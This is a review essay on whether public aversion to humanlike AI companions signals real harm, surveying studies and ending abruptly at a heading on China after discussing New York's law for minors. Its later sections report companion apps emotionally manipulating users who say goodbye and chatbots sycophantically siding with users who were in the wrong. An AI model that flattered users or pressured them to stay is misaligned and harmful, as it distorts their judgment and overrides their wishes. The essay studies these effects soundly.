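*Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people get used to an eerie robot over three meetings. The 58 participants, all students in Japan, talked to either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man, or Robovie R2, which looks like a machine. The researchers gave the android a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements to make it more uncanny. Two of the three conversations were mock job interviews, in which the robot was either encouraging or rude.

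On a five-point scale, the average eeriness rating for the two robots fell from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, a drop that could be due to chance. The android stayed eerier than the machine-like robot, by about 0.3 points on average. A reaction-time test of how strongly participants associated the robot with eeriness showed no change. The session took only about an hour, though, so people might still get used to an android they saw every day.

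The robot's behavior affected how eerie participants found it almost as much as its body did. They rated the rude robots 0.27 points eerier than the encouraging ones. Unease at a robot can therefore be partly a response to how it behaves, which is more useful to a regulator than a response to how it looks.

Experience with one kind of robot may not carry over to another. Strait (2018), in *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley*, had 71 students do a simple task with a person or with a robot of low or moderate human likeness. The students then looked at pictures of other robots and people, and could press a key to remove any of them. They removed 66% of the highly humanlike robots because they felt unnerved, compared with 37% of the least humanlike robots and 13% of the people. This suggests that a friendly encounter with a simpler robot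 is not enough to prevent aversion to highly humanlike ones. The experiment doesn't show whether people get used to androids, since none of the students had met a highly humanlike robot.

Familiarity can even make people more sensitive. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* reports that people find a distorted face more uncanny when they know the original, apparently because they notice the changes more easily. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that people who had become expert at recognizing greebles, invented objects that nobody sees outside experiments, likewise found misshapen ones more uncanny. Someone who has talked to chatbots for years might similarly feel no unease about chatbots in general but notice at once when one starts to flatter them or act clingy.

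### Users, non-users and the selection problem

The largest differences in attitude are between people who already use companion chatbots and people who don't. In *Chatbots as social companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and 135 people who did not use one. The table gives their average answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are more favourable.

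| How people would feel if the chatbot... | Users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| developed real emotions | 5.46 | 3.05 | 2.41 |
| became a living being | 5.69 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
| was something they depended on a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

These gaps are far larger than any change in the experiments, but they don't show how much experience changed anyone's view. People who find companion chatbots repellent seldom sign up for one. Suppose 20 people in 100 would rate a companion chatbot at 6 and the other 80 would rate it at 2. If only the 20 become users and nobody changes their mind, users will rate it four points higher than non-users even though experience had no effect.

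People who try a chatbot and dislike it also stop using it, which widens the gap further. Guingrich and Graziano recruited users from a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts, which probably has few disappointed customers. The weak link that Eriksson and colleagues found between experience of AI and acceptance of it is ambiguous in the same way.

Guingrich and Graziano's later trial gives a rough idea of how many people leave. They paid 183 people, randomly assigned to two groups, to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had used it again and only six were still using it, while 40 (62%) in the word-game group had played again. A survey of current Replika users at that point would have missed the other 59 people in the Replika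 group, even if they had stopped out of boredom rather than aversion.

Heavy use of chatbots doesn't lead everyone to the same attitude toward AI. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. The Replika users generally viewed AI more positively, while the ChatGPT users were more cautious. Perhaps companionship warms people to AI more than office work does, or perhaps people who already like AI are more willing to try a companion. The survey can't separate these explanations.

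### Differences between cultures

People don't choose the culture they grow up in, so comparing cultures avoids this kind of selection, though cultures differ in many other ways. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine compared East Asian and Western attitudes in two studies, which PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* summarizes. In the first, 675 students at a Canadian university read an exchange in which someone felt emotionally connected either to a chatbot or to another person. The chatbot version unnerved students more than the human one, but the difference was smaller among students of East Asian descent than among those of European descent.

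The second study covered 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did, relative to talking to a friend or stranger. The earlier difference in unease did not clearly reappear. Compared with the human version, the chatbot version unnerved Japanese and American participants by similar amounts, and the difference between Chinese and American participants could have been due to chance.

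Japanese participants expected more enjoyment than Americans but reported about the same amount of experience with advanced technology, so familiarity does not seem to explain that difference. Chinese participants did report more experience than Americans. For both countries, readiness to see technology as humanlike explained part of the difference in expected enjoyment, even after the researchers accounted for exposure. They measured exposure with a single question, so they may have underestimated its effect. Still, some people seem to be comfortable with companion chatbots because of how they think about machines, without first having to get used to them.

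In the first study, East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot's company less than those born elsewhere. This fits Kelly's point that people learn from those around them what to find repellent. If so, aversion could fade in people who have never used a companion chatbot, just because their friends stop showing disgust at it.

### How far companion use has spread

Humanlike AI is becoming part of ordinary life. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adult internet users have social or emotional dealings with AI. But the definition is broad enough to include anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves in the previous six months, which 66% of these users had done. Only 20% of them had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

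A single survey can't show whether aversion is falling, and companion use could spread without changing how people who dislike it feel. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 36% of adults under 30 used AI companions, compared with 14% of adults aged 65 and over. If experience removed people's objections, young adults should be much less negative than older ones. But in Pew's poll on chatbots and loneliness, young adults who took a side were almost as likely as the oldest group to say that chatbots hurt lonely people.

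Many companion users also have reservations. In the survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wants to keep them talking. A majority expected AI to increase social isolation. One wrote, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me," despite having used AI for at least one purpose the survey counted as companionship.

### Correction and habituation

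Even if aversion fades, it may not have been a mistake. Kass saw this possibility when he quoted Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who says that man gets used to everything. Raskolnikov is thinking of a family that wept at first over living on the money a daughter earns as a prostitute, and then stopped. But a moment later he wonders whether he is wrong and the horror was only prejudice.

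A reaction can fade in two ways, which correspond to Raskolnikov's two thoughts. In correction, people learn that the danger is less likely than they thought, as they did with IVF when healthy children were born. In habituation, repetition alone weakens the reaction. Someone in a room with a gas leak may stop smelling the gas, although the room is no safer. Złotowski and colleagues similarly distinguish between losing a negative reaction because a new thing turns out to be harmless and reacting less to a strong stimulus because it keeps recurring.

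Neither defenders nor sceptics of repugnance can settle what its fading or persistence shows by choosing whichever explanation suits them. If a defender says that lasting repugnance shows wisdom and fading repugnance shows coarsening, no evidence could count against repugnance. A sceptic has the same problem if they treat fading as proof of error and persistence as proof of stubbornness.

If experience corrects people's aversion, it should also make their beliefs more accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed. The participants who talked to a chatbot in April 2023 became more realistic about its abilities. But Replika users rated their chatbot's capacity to feel at 3.60 out of 7, while non-users rated it at 1.96. If today's chatbots feel nothing, the non-users were closer to the truth. The users may have held this belief before they started, but it is hard to argue that they overcame their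 aversion by discovering that Replika was only a machine. Other people seem to keep their beliefs separate from their feelings. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy users and found some who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities.

A regulator mainly needs to know whether the aversion that remains distinguishes harmful products from harmless ones better than the original aversion did. The table uses invented figures to show how the reaction could change as people gain experience. Every case starts with a 20% chance that a product is harmful.

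| Who is reacting | Harmful products that repel them | Harmless products that repel them | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if they recoil | Chance of harm if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| Experienced users who have corrected their errors | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Experienced users whose reactions have dulled equally | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 25% | 18% |
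| Experienced users whom harmful products have charmed | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 11% | 25% |

Aversion to harmless products falls in all three groups of experienced users, so a survey about only a harmless chatbot could not distinguish these groups. If reactions have merely dulled, recoil is as informative as before, but its absence is less reassuring. If harmful products win people over more effectively than harmless ones, a regulator who relied on experienced users would do worse than one who relied on newcomers.

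### How to tell them apart

The most direct test would compare how aversion fades for harmful and harmless features. Suppose trials had established that a chatbot's protests when users say goodbye keep them talking against their wishes, and that an odd voice does no harm. Researchers could measure how much newcomers dislike each feature, have them use a chatbot with both for three months, and measure again. If people stopped minding the voice but still disliked the protests, experience would have improved their judgement. If both reactions faded equally, experience would have dulled their aversion without improving their judgement. If people came to find the protests endearing but still disliked the voice, their comfort with a feature would not be evidence that it was safe.

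The Replika survey offers slight evidence that experience improves judgement. Users were much happier than non-users about a chatbot with emotions, but they were only neutral about depending on one, which is the survey item closest to a recognized harm. The selection problem weakens this evidence, since people who join a Replika forum may have felt that way from the start. Users who say their chatbot agrees with them too much have noticed a specific fault, though they may not be put off by it.

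Researchers could also separate the effect of information from the effect of repeated exposure. One group would read trustworthy evidence that a chatbot is safe but never use it, and another would see the chatbot every day but learn nothing about its safety. A fall in aversion would be better explained by the correction of a mistaken belief if it occurred only in the first group, and by habituation if it occurred only in the second. The comparison works only for a product that researchers have good reason to think is safe, because otherwise they could be reassuring people about a dangerous one.

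Retesting people after a break from the product could also help show whether their aversion faded through habituation or learning. Habituated reactions often return after a rest, whereas someone who has learned that a product is harmless should still know it six months later. The people who stopped using Replika after Guingrich and Graziano's trial would be good subjects because they were randomly assigned to use it.

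Finally, researchers could ask whether users who have been harmed regain their aversion. People who lost it because they thought a chatbot was safe should recoil again when they learn otherwise, whereas people whose reactions have dulled may accept that the chatbot harmed them and still feel nothing when it begs them to stay. Regained aversion would need careful interpretation, because someone who has been hurt may resent even the product's harmless features. Researchers could check for this by showing these users unfamiliar chatbots with and without the feature that hurt them.

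Harm does not always bring aversion back. In 2023, after Italy imposed sanctions on Replika over the risk to children, its owner removed erotic content from the app. Guingrich and Graziano recount that some users felt as though they had been through a real breakup. These users were grieving the loss of their companion, so the episode may have shown them how dependent they were without making companions less appealing.

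Any such study would have to include people who have stopped using companion chatbots. If harmed users regain their aversion and leave, a survey of the remaining users will find little aversion, and it will look as though experience has shown the product to be safe.

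## Whether the systems people recoil from are the harmful ones

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people recoil more from harmful humanlike systems than from harmless ones. Such a test would measure how much each of a range of products repels people and how much it harms them. But researchers have studied whether companion chatbots harm people, and several experiments have varied one feature of a chatbot and recorded both how users felt about it and how it affected them.

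### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experimental evidence that talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seems to come from feeling heard. In a separate six-week study, college students given a wellness-oriented companion ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who weren't given one.

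Comparing a chatbot with a stranger sets an easy standard, because the main worry is that chatbots will displace friends. In another study that the paper cites, texting every day with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The comparison may have been unfair to the AI, since the human pairs had briefly met face to face and the chatbot may have forgotten earlier conversations. The researchers also gave each lonely person a willing peer, which lonely people often don't have in ordinary life.

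A larger trial had less encouraging results. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

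Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting point. But participants chose how long to talk, and some may have talked more because their month was going badly.

If human likeness is the danger, the engaging voice should do the most harm, because it is the most humanlike of the three versions. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the system, those who used this voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. But the voice users spent longer on it, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and comparing people at equal times leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping them talking. Dependence was also low across the sample at first, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial therefore doesn't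 show whether an expressive voice is dangerous or safe.

### Longer use and lonelier users

A month may be too short for a chatbot to displace someone's friends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. These results are consistent with chatbots displacing time with other people.

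The link was small. Intensity of use one standard deviation above average was associated, through reduced social contact, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured chatbot use, social contact and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who had lost touch with friends for other reasons may have turned to chatbots afterwards. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict wellbeing at the end once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use.

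Gallup's 2026 study of young people is much larger but has the same problem. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup warns that lonely people may seek out AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that something else may explain the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town might be lonely and also have more free evenings to use a chatbot.

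Studies that follow people over time find both benefits and harms. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarizes research by Yuan and colleagues, who combined interviews with social media posts. Users described emotional support and a chance to practice social situations, but a non-randomized comparison found that companion users increasingly expressed several kinds of distress. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that the effects vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use. It cites evidence that companions are very useful to isolated people, but that heavy, dependent use worsens loneliness most among people with little human support. The people companions help most may therefore also be the most vulnerable to harm.

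Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that lawsuits have followed the deaths of young chatbot users. The suits allege harms far graver than a lower wellbeing score, but individual cases cannot show how common such harms are.

### How hard a chatbot seeks a relationship

An AI companion that acts as if it wants a relationship with its user is close to what the public most objects to. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this behaviour makes people attached to a chatbot. They used a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. With it they made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal (-1) to intensely sociable (+1). The sociable versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived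 through things and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People liked the relationship-seeking versions more than the cold ones and became more attached to them. On 100-point scales, they felt about 10 points better understood and 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 6 points higher. In a comparison group that had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no difference to people's wish for AI companionship a month later.

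Liking and attachment both peaked at about +0.5, and the most sociable version put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley and suggest that displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may repel people when they exceed what people expect from a machine. Within the warm half of the range, a regulator who investigated only the version that repelled people would therefore have missed the one that produced the most attachment.

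Commercial models are already close to the enjoyable dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about +0.3. They also found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Attachment is not necessarily harmful, and four weeks of talking to a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers found a possible early sign of dependence in 23% of participants, who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, or one more for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics. But the pattern alone does not establish dependence. The average rise in sadness came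 mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose harmless habits.

The topic of conversation mattered more to people's emotional health than the chatbot's warmth. Those who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have wasted time that could have done them more good. These conversations had the worse result even though an observer would be unlikely to recoil from a polite machine asking about someone's day.

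In this experiment, participants' attraction to the relationship-seeking versions faded. They initially found these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session, so first impressions overrated them. A month with the relationship-seeking versions also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. This is a problem for the counterfeit-signal argument, because people who come to believe an AI has feelings have less reason to recoil when it displays them.

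### Human likeness on its own

Relationship-seeking combines several behaviours, some of which have little to do with seeming human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing human likeness alone. The researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) to chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. One group's chatbot had a human name and a human emoji, used slang and varied its response speed as a person would. A second group's chatbot was warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The third group's chatbot had both sets of features, and the fourth group's had neither.

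People found the most humanlike version of the chatbot more human, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the average was practically the same for the most and least humanlike versions. The typical person using the most humanlike version did send more messages than about 60% of the people using the least humanlike one, but that version also wrote more, which may have encouraged them.

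These results weaken the claim that human likeness alone makes people trust AI too much, at least in short, casual chats. They don't extend to lonely people confiding in a companion chatbot. The researchers also instructed the chatbot not to deceive anyone, which in a preliminary study stopped it from claiming to have emotions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of such claims.

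Brazilians responded to humanlike design by trusting the chatbot more, seeing it more as a friend and being more willing to use it again. Japanese participants who got the human name and casual style without the added warmth trusted it less, saw it less as a friend and were less willing to use it again. The groups were small, with about 100 people per version in each country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. If the result holds up, the same design attracts one public and repels another. If misplaced trust is the danger, that danger is greatest in the country where people recoil least, but nobody checked whether the Brazilians' trust was misplaced.

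In the preliminary study of 1,100 people in ten countries, few showed signs of recoil, and 76% said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used.

### Farewells that keep people talking

The clearest test of whether people recoil from manipulation comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. To find out how often the apps try to stop people leaving, the researchers first had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and read the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. There were no manipulative replies on the sixth, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation.

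Flourish, too, is a machine that offers emotional support and acts as a companion. Someone who recoils from AI companionship as such would reject both Flourish and PolyBuzz, even though they behave very differently when a user wants to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with replies taken from the apps. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 different people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticize it to others.

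| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Would give up the app | Would criticize it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| A hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| A demand: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
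| A complaint: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| A plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The plea repelled people almost as much as the grabbed arm, but it was the least effective of the five manipulative replies. The hook kept people six times as long as a neutral farewell, and they were no more inclined to give up the app or criticize it, even though they rated the hook as more manipulative. People could apparently recognize manipulation without being put off by it, so asking them what is manipulative would have been a better guide here than asking what is repellent.

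However, people had reason to recoil, since the three replies that clearly repelled them all kept them talking longer than a neutral farewell did. Someone who distrusts a companion that says "I need you" is reacting to a line that does prolong conversations, but lacks a similar reaction to the more effective line.

Recoiling from a reply did not help people leave either. The angrier a reply made them, the more they wrote, often to correct the chatbot or complain. Others stayed to be polite. Of the people who wrote back after the plea, 21% reacted negatively and 54% answered politely, some offering reassurance. Across all five manipulative replies, three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

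The harm in this experiment was slight. The hook kept users about 80 seconds longer, a delay most people would forget. If it worked every night, it would take about eight hours a year, but people might well learn that the "one more thing" is never interesting. The better reason for concern is that enjoyment did not explain why users stayed. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so a companion can delay users who aren't attached to it.

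### Flattery

The evidence of harm is stronger for flattery by AI systems than for any humanlike feature, and people enjoy being flattered. Researchers call this flattery sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or endorse what they have done regardless of merit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

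Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined quarrels, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

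An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how users felt about the flattering chatbot. In the real conflicts, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair," about as often as the people whose chatbot had disagreed with them.

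The experiments may overstate the harm. In the discussions of real conflicts, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap may come from a harsh chatbot making people feel guilty, and a balanced adviser would probably have produced results in between. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and telling people they were right does no harm if they were. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had already judged them. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologized.

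One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm, casual and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Recoiling from chatbots that sound human would therefore not protect someone from flattery, because a machine-like reply can flatter just as effectively. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and this made no difference either. Labelling the reply as AI, which is one of the public's clearest demands, would not have helped these users.

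### Intelligence mistaken for goodness

People may also trust an AI's character because they are impressed by its ability. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, investigated this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the early studies, people rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral, although they had not been told that it was.

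Myers and Everett contrast this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety research that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goals. They don't assume the thesis is true, and they acknowledge evidence that today's more capable systems tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this to the effort developers put into safety training, not to intelligence itself. People who judge systems by their intelligence may therefore be roughly right about today's products for the wrong reason, and they would misjudge a clever model that had not received the training.

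Participants were still somewhat wary of the more intelligent AI, which they also rated as more dangerous. They seem to have thought it was both better intentioned and more powerful. They had only read about these AI systems, so their judgements may not carry over to a companion that someone talks to every day. But if they do, a companion that remembers every conversation and always finds the right words will seem kinder than a clumsy one, and be less likely to seem creepy, even if the same company designed both to keep users talking.

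### Recoil set against harm

The table gives one example of each combination of recoil and harm. "Harm" includes small and short-term effects, and "no harm found" does not mean anyone has shown the feature to be safe.

| | People recoil | People do not recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Harm found | A companion that begs departing users to stay. Strong evidence that this repels people and delays them; almost none about lasting harm. | Advice that flatters the user. Strong evidence that people prefer it and become less willing to make amends; no evidence yet about what they later do. |
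| No harm found | Slang and a chummy manner. Moderate evidence: most British respondents objected to slang, but experiments found no extra trust from humanlike design and no effect of a casual style on judgement. | A cool, businesslike chatbot. Moderate evidence: people warmed to it over a month and their wellbeing did not suffer. |

At the end of Kirk and colleagues' experiment, even the coldest, businesslike version of the chatbot left some people feeling worse: 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

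People recoil from some harmful systems and some harmless ones, but not from others of both kinds, so recoil is a useful but unreliable sign of harm. The likelihood ratio also depends on how many products fall into each of these four groups, which four chosen examples cannot show. The farewell experiments come closest to an estimate. Of the five replies that kept people talking, three made them clearly more inclined to criticize the app, which suggests that people recoil from about 60% of such tactics. But the only harmless reply in the comparison was a neutral farewell, so the experiments don't show how often people recoil from harmless replies.

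The ratio for AI companions as a whole probably depends on what share of the harmful ones pressure users rather than charm them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people recoil from 80% of the harmful products that use pressure, 10% of the harmful products that use charm and 30% of harmless products. If half of the harmful products use pressure, people recoil from 45% of harmful products. The ratio of 45% to 30% is 1.5, so learning that people recoil from a product raises the estimated chance that it is harmful from 20% to 27%. If only a fifth use pressure, people recoil from 24% of harmful products, the ratio is 0.8, and the estimate falls from 20% to 17%. Recoil leaves the estimate unchanged when about 29% of harmful products use pressure.

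For farewells, the mix in 2025 was closer to the first case. Pleas, demands and restraint, the three kinds that clearly repel people, made up about half of the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected from the apps. That share may fall, because a company that studies its cancellations has a commercial reason to drop the pleas and keep the hooks. Training could have a similar effect, since developers often tune models on users' ratings of single conversations, and flattery and warmth both earn high ratings.

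## How lawmakers have used public aversion

Officials who restrict humanlike AI seldom cite disgust. In a speech published by the Australian Government (2026), the communications minister said she was "disgusted" by reports of adults grooming children on the gaming platform Roblox, not by humanlike AI. The people behind the main laws on humanlike AI have mostly cited deaths, expert warnings and the number of children who use it. These reasons support some of their restrictions much better than others. Aversion may help explain the less well-supported restrictions, though speeches can't prove that it does.

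### New York's twelve banned features

The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Five of them could be dangerous however mechanical the chatbot sounded:

- promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug use
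- encouraging secrecy or isolation
- sexually explicit content
- flattery
- putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails

Six others concern human likeness. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, alive or has human emotions, or mislead the child about the fact that it is a machine without feelings. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, offer opinions as its own, make emotional appeals or bring up the child's emotions unprompted. The attorney general may ban further features that simulate companionship. A chatbot may not use health or personal information that the child gave it in a previous session or more than twelve hours earlier.

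Supporters of the law mostly talked about the most severe harms. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hochul pointed to the death of Adam Raine, a California boy who confided in ChatGPT before his suicide at 16. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, also named Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Attorney General Letitia James said there was "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose children to inappropriate and dangerous content. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, said more than 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed it.

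A suicide is an obvious reason to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a weaker reason to stop them from having opinions. Supporters could reply that a teenager confides in a chatbot, and follows its worst advice, because it acts like a friend. That is plausible, and the experiments that found no extra trust in humanlike chatbots don't refute it, because they tested adults in casual conversation. But the law contains no findings, so its text doesn't show which danger legislators meant each restriction to prevent.

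Hochul has also given a reason that doesn't depend on injury. She says, in a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Save Them from That*, that young people's first relationship is no longer with a human being and that "we have to save them from that." This is a judgement about how children should grow up, and it is the official reason closest to public aversion. Voters may share it, and on the democratic view they are entitled to act on it, especially for children. But studies of teenagers' health could not show that it is correct.

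According to Gioino's *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (2026), the governor's office also cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These figures measure popularity rather than harm. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, notes that in the same survey about a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion did or said, while nearly 40% had applied social skills they practised with a companion to real relationships. Common Sense Media had helped to develop the bill, so it was not a neutral source.

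### Vague terms and age checks

Business groups objected that the bill would cover far more than companions. An early version regulated any "advanced chatbot." The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* called that category far too broad because it included every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Lawmakers renamed the category "covered AI companion" but kept nearly the same definition, so a homework helper legally counts as a companion. The law exempts tools for customer service, research and technical help only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

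Read literally, the law could forbid an AI history tutor to speak as Abraham Lincoln, because the tutor would be suggesting it is a human character. It could also forbid "I'm your maths tutor," which implies a professional relationship, and "I think your second paragraph is stronger," which sounds like a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general can write rules to settle such cases, but companies have only about two months between the signing and the date the law takes effect.

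The limit on memory could even make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and mentions on Tuesday that she is giving away her favourite things. The second remark is much more worrying in light of the first, but the law forbids the chatbot from using what she said on Monday. New York's earlier law on AI companions, which remains in force, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, so companies will have to work out how to obey both laws.

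The law also affects adults, because companies may offer the banned features only to people whose age they have checked. An adult who refuses the check gets the children's version. A company can't rely only on a user's word that they are over 18. It must offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company, and it must delete the data afterwards. These safeguards partly address the privacy objection, but JCOTS points out that users can get round many age checks.

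Some companies may find it easier to exclude children altogether. Stanciuc reports that a technology industry group warned the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. The group has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real, because Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025 without any such law. Losing a good tutor would hurt teenagers much more than losing a chatbot that pressures them to keep chatting.

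### China's Interim Measures

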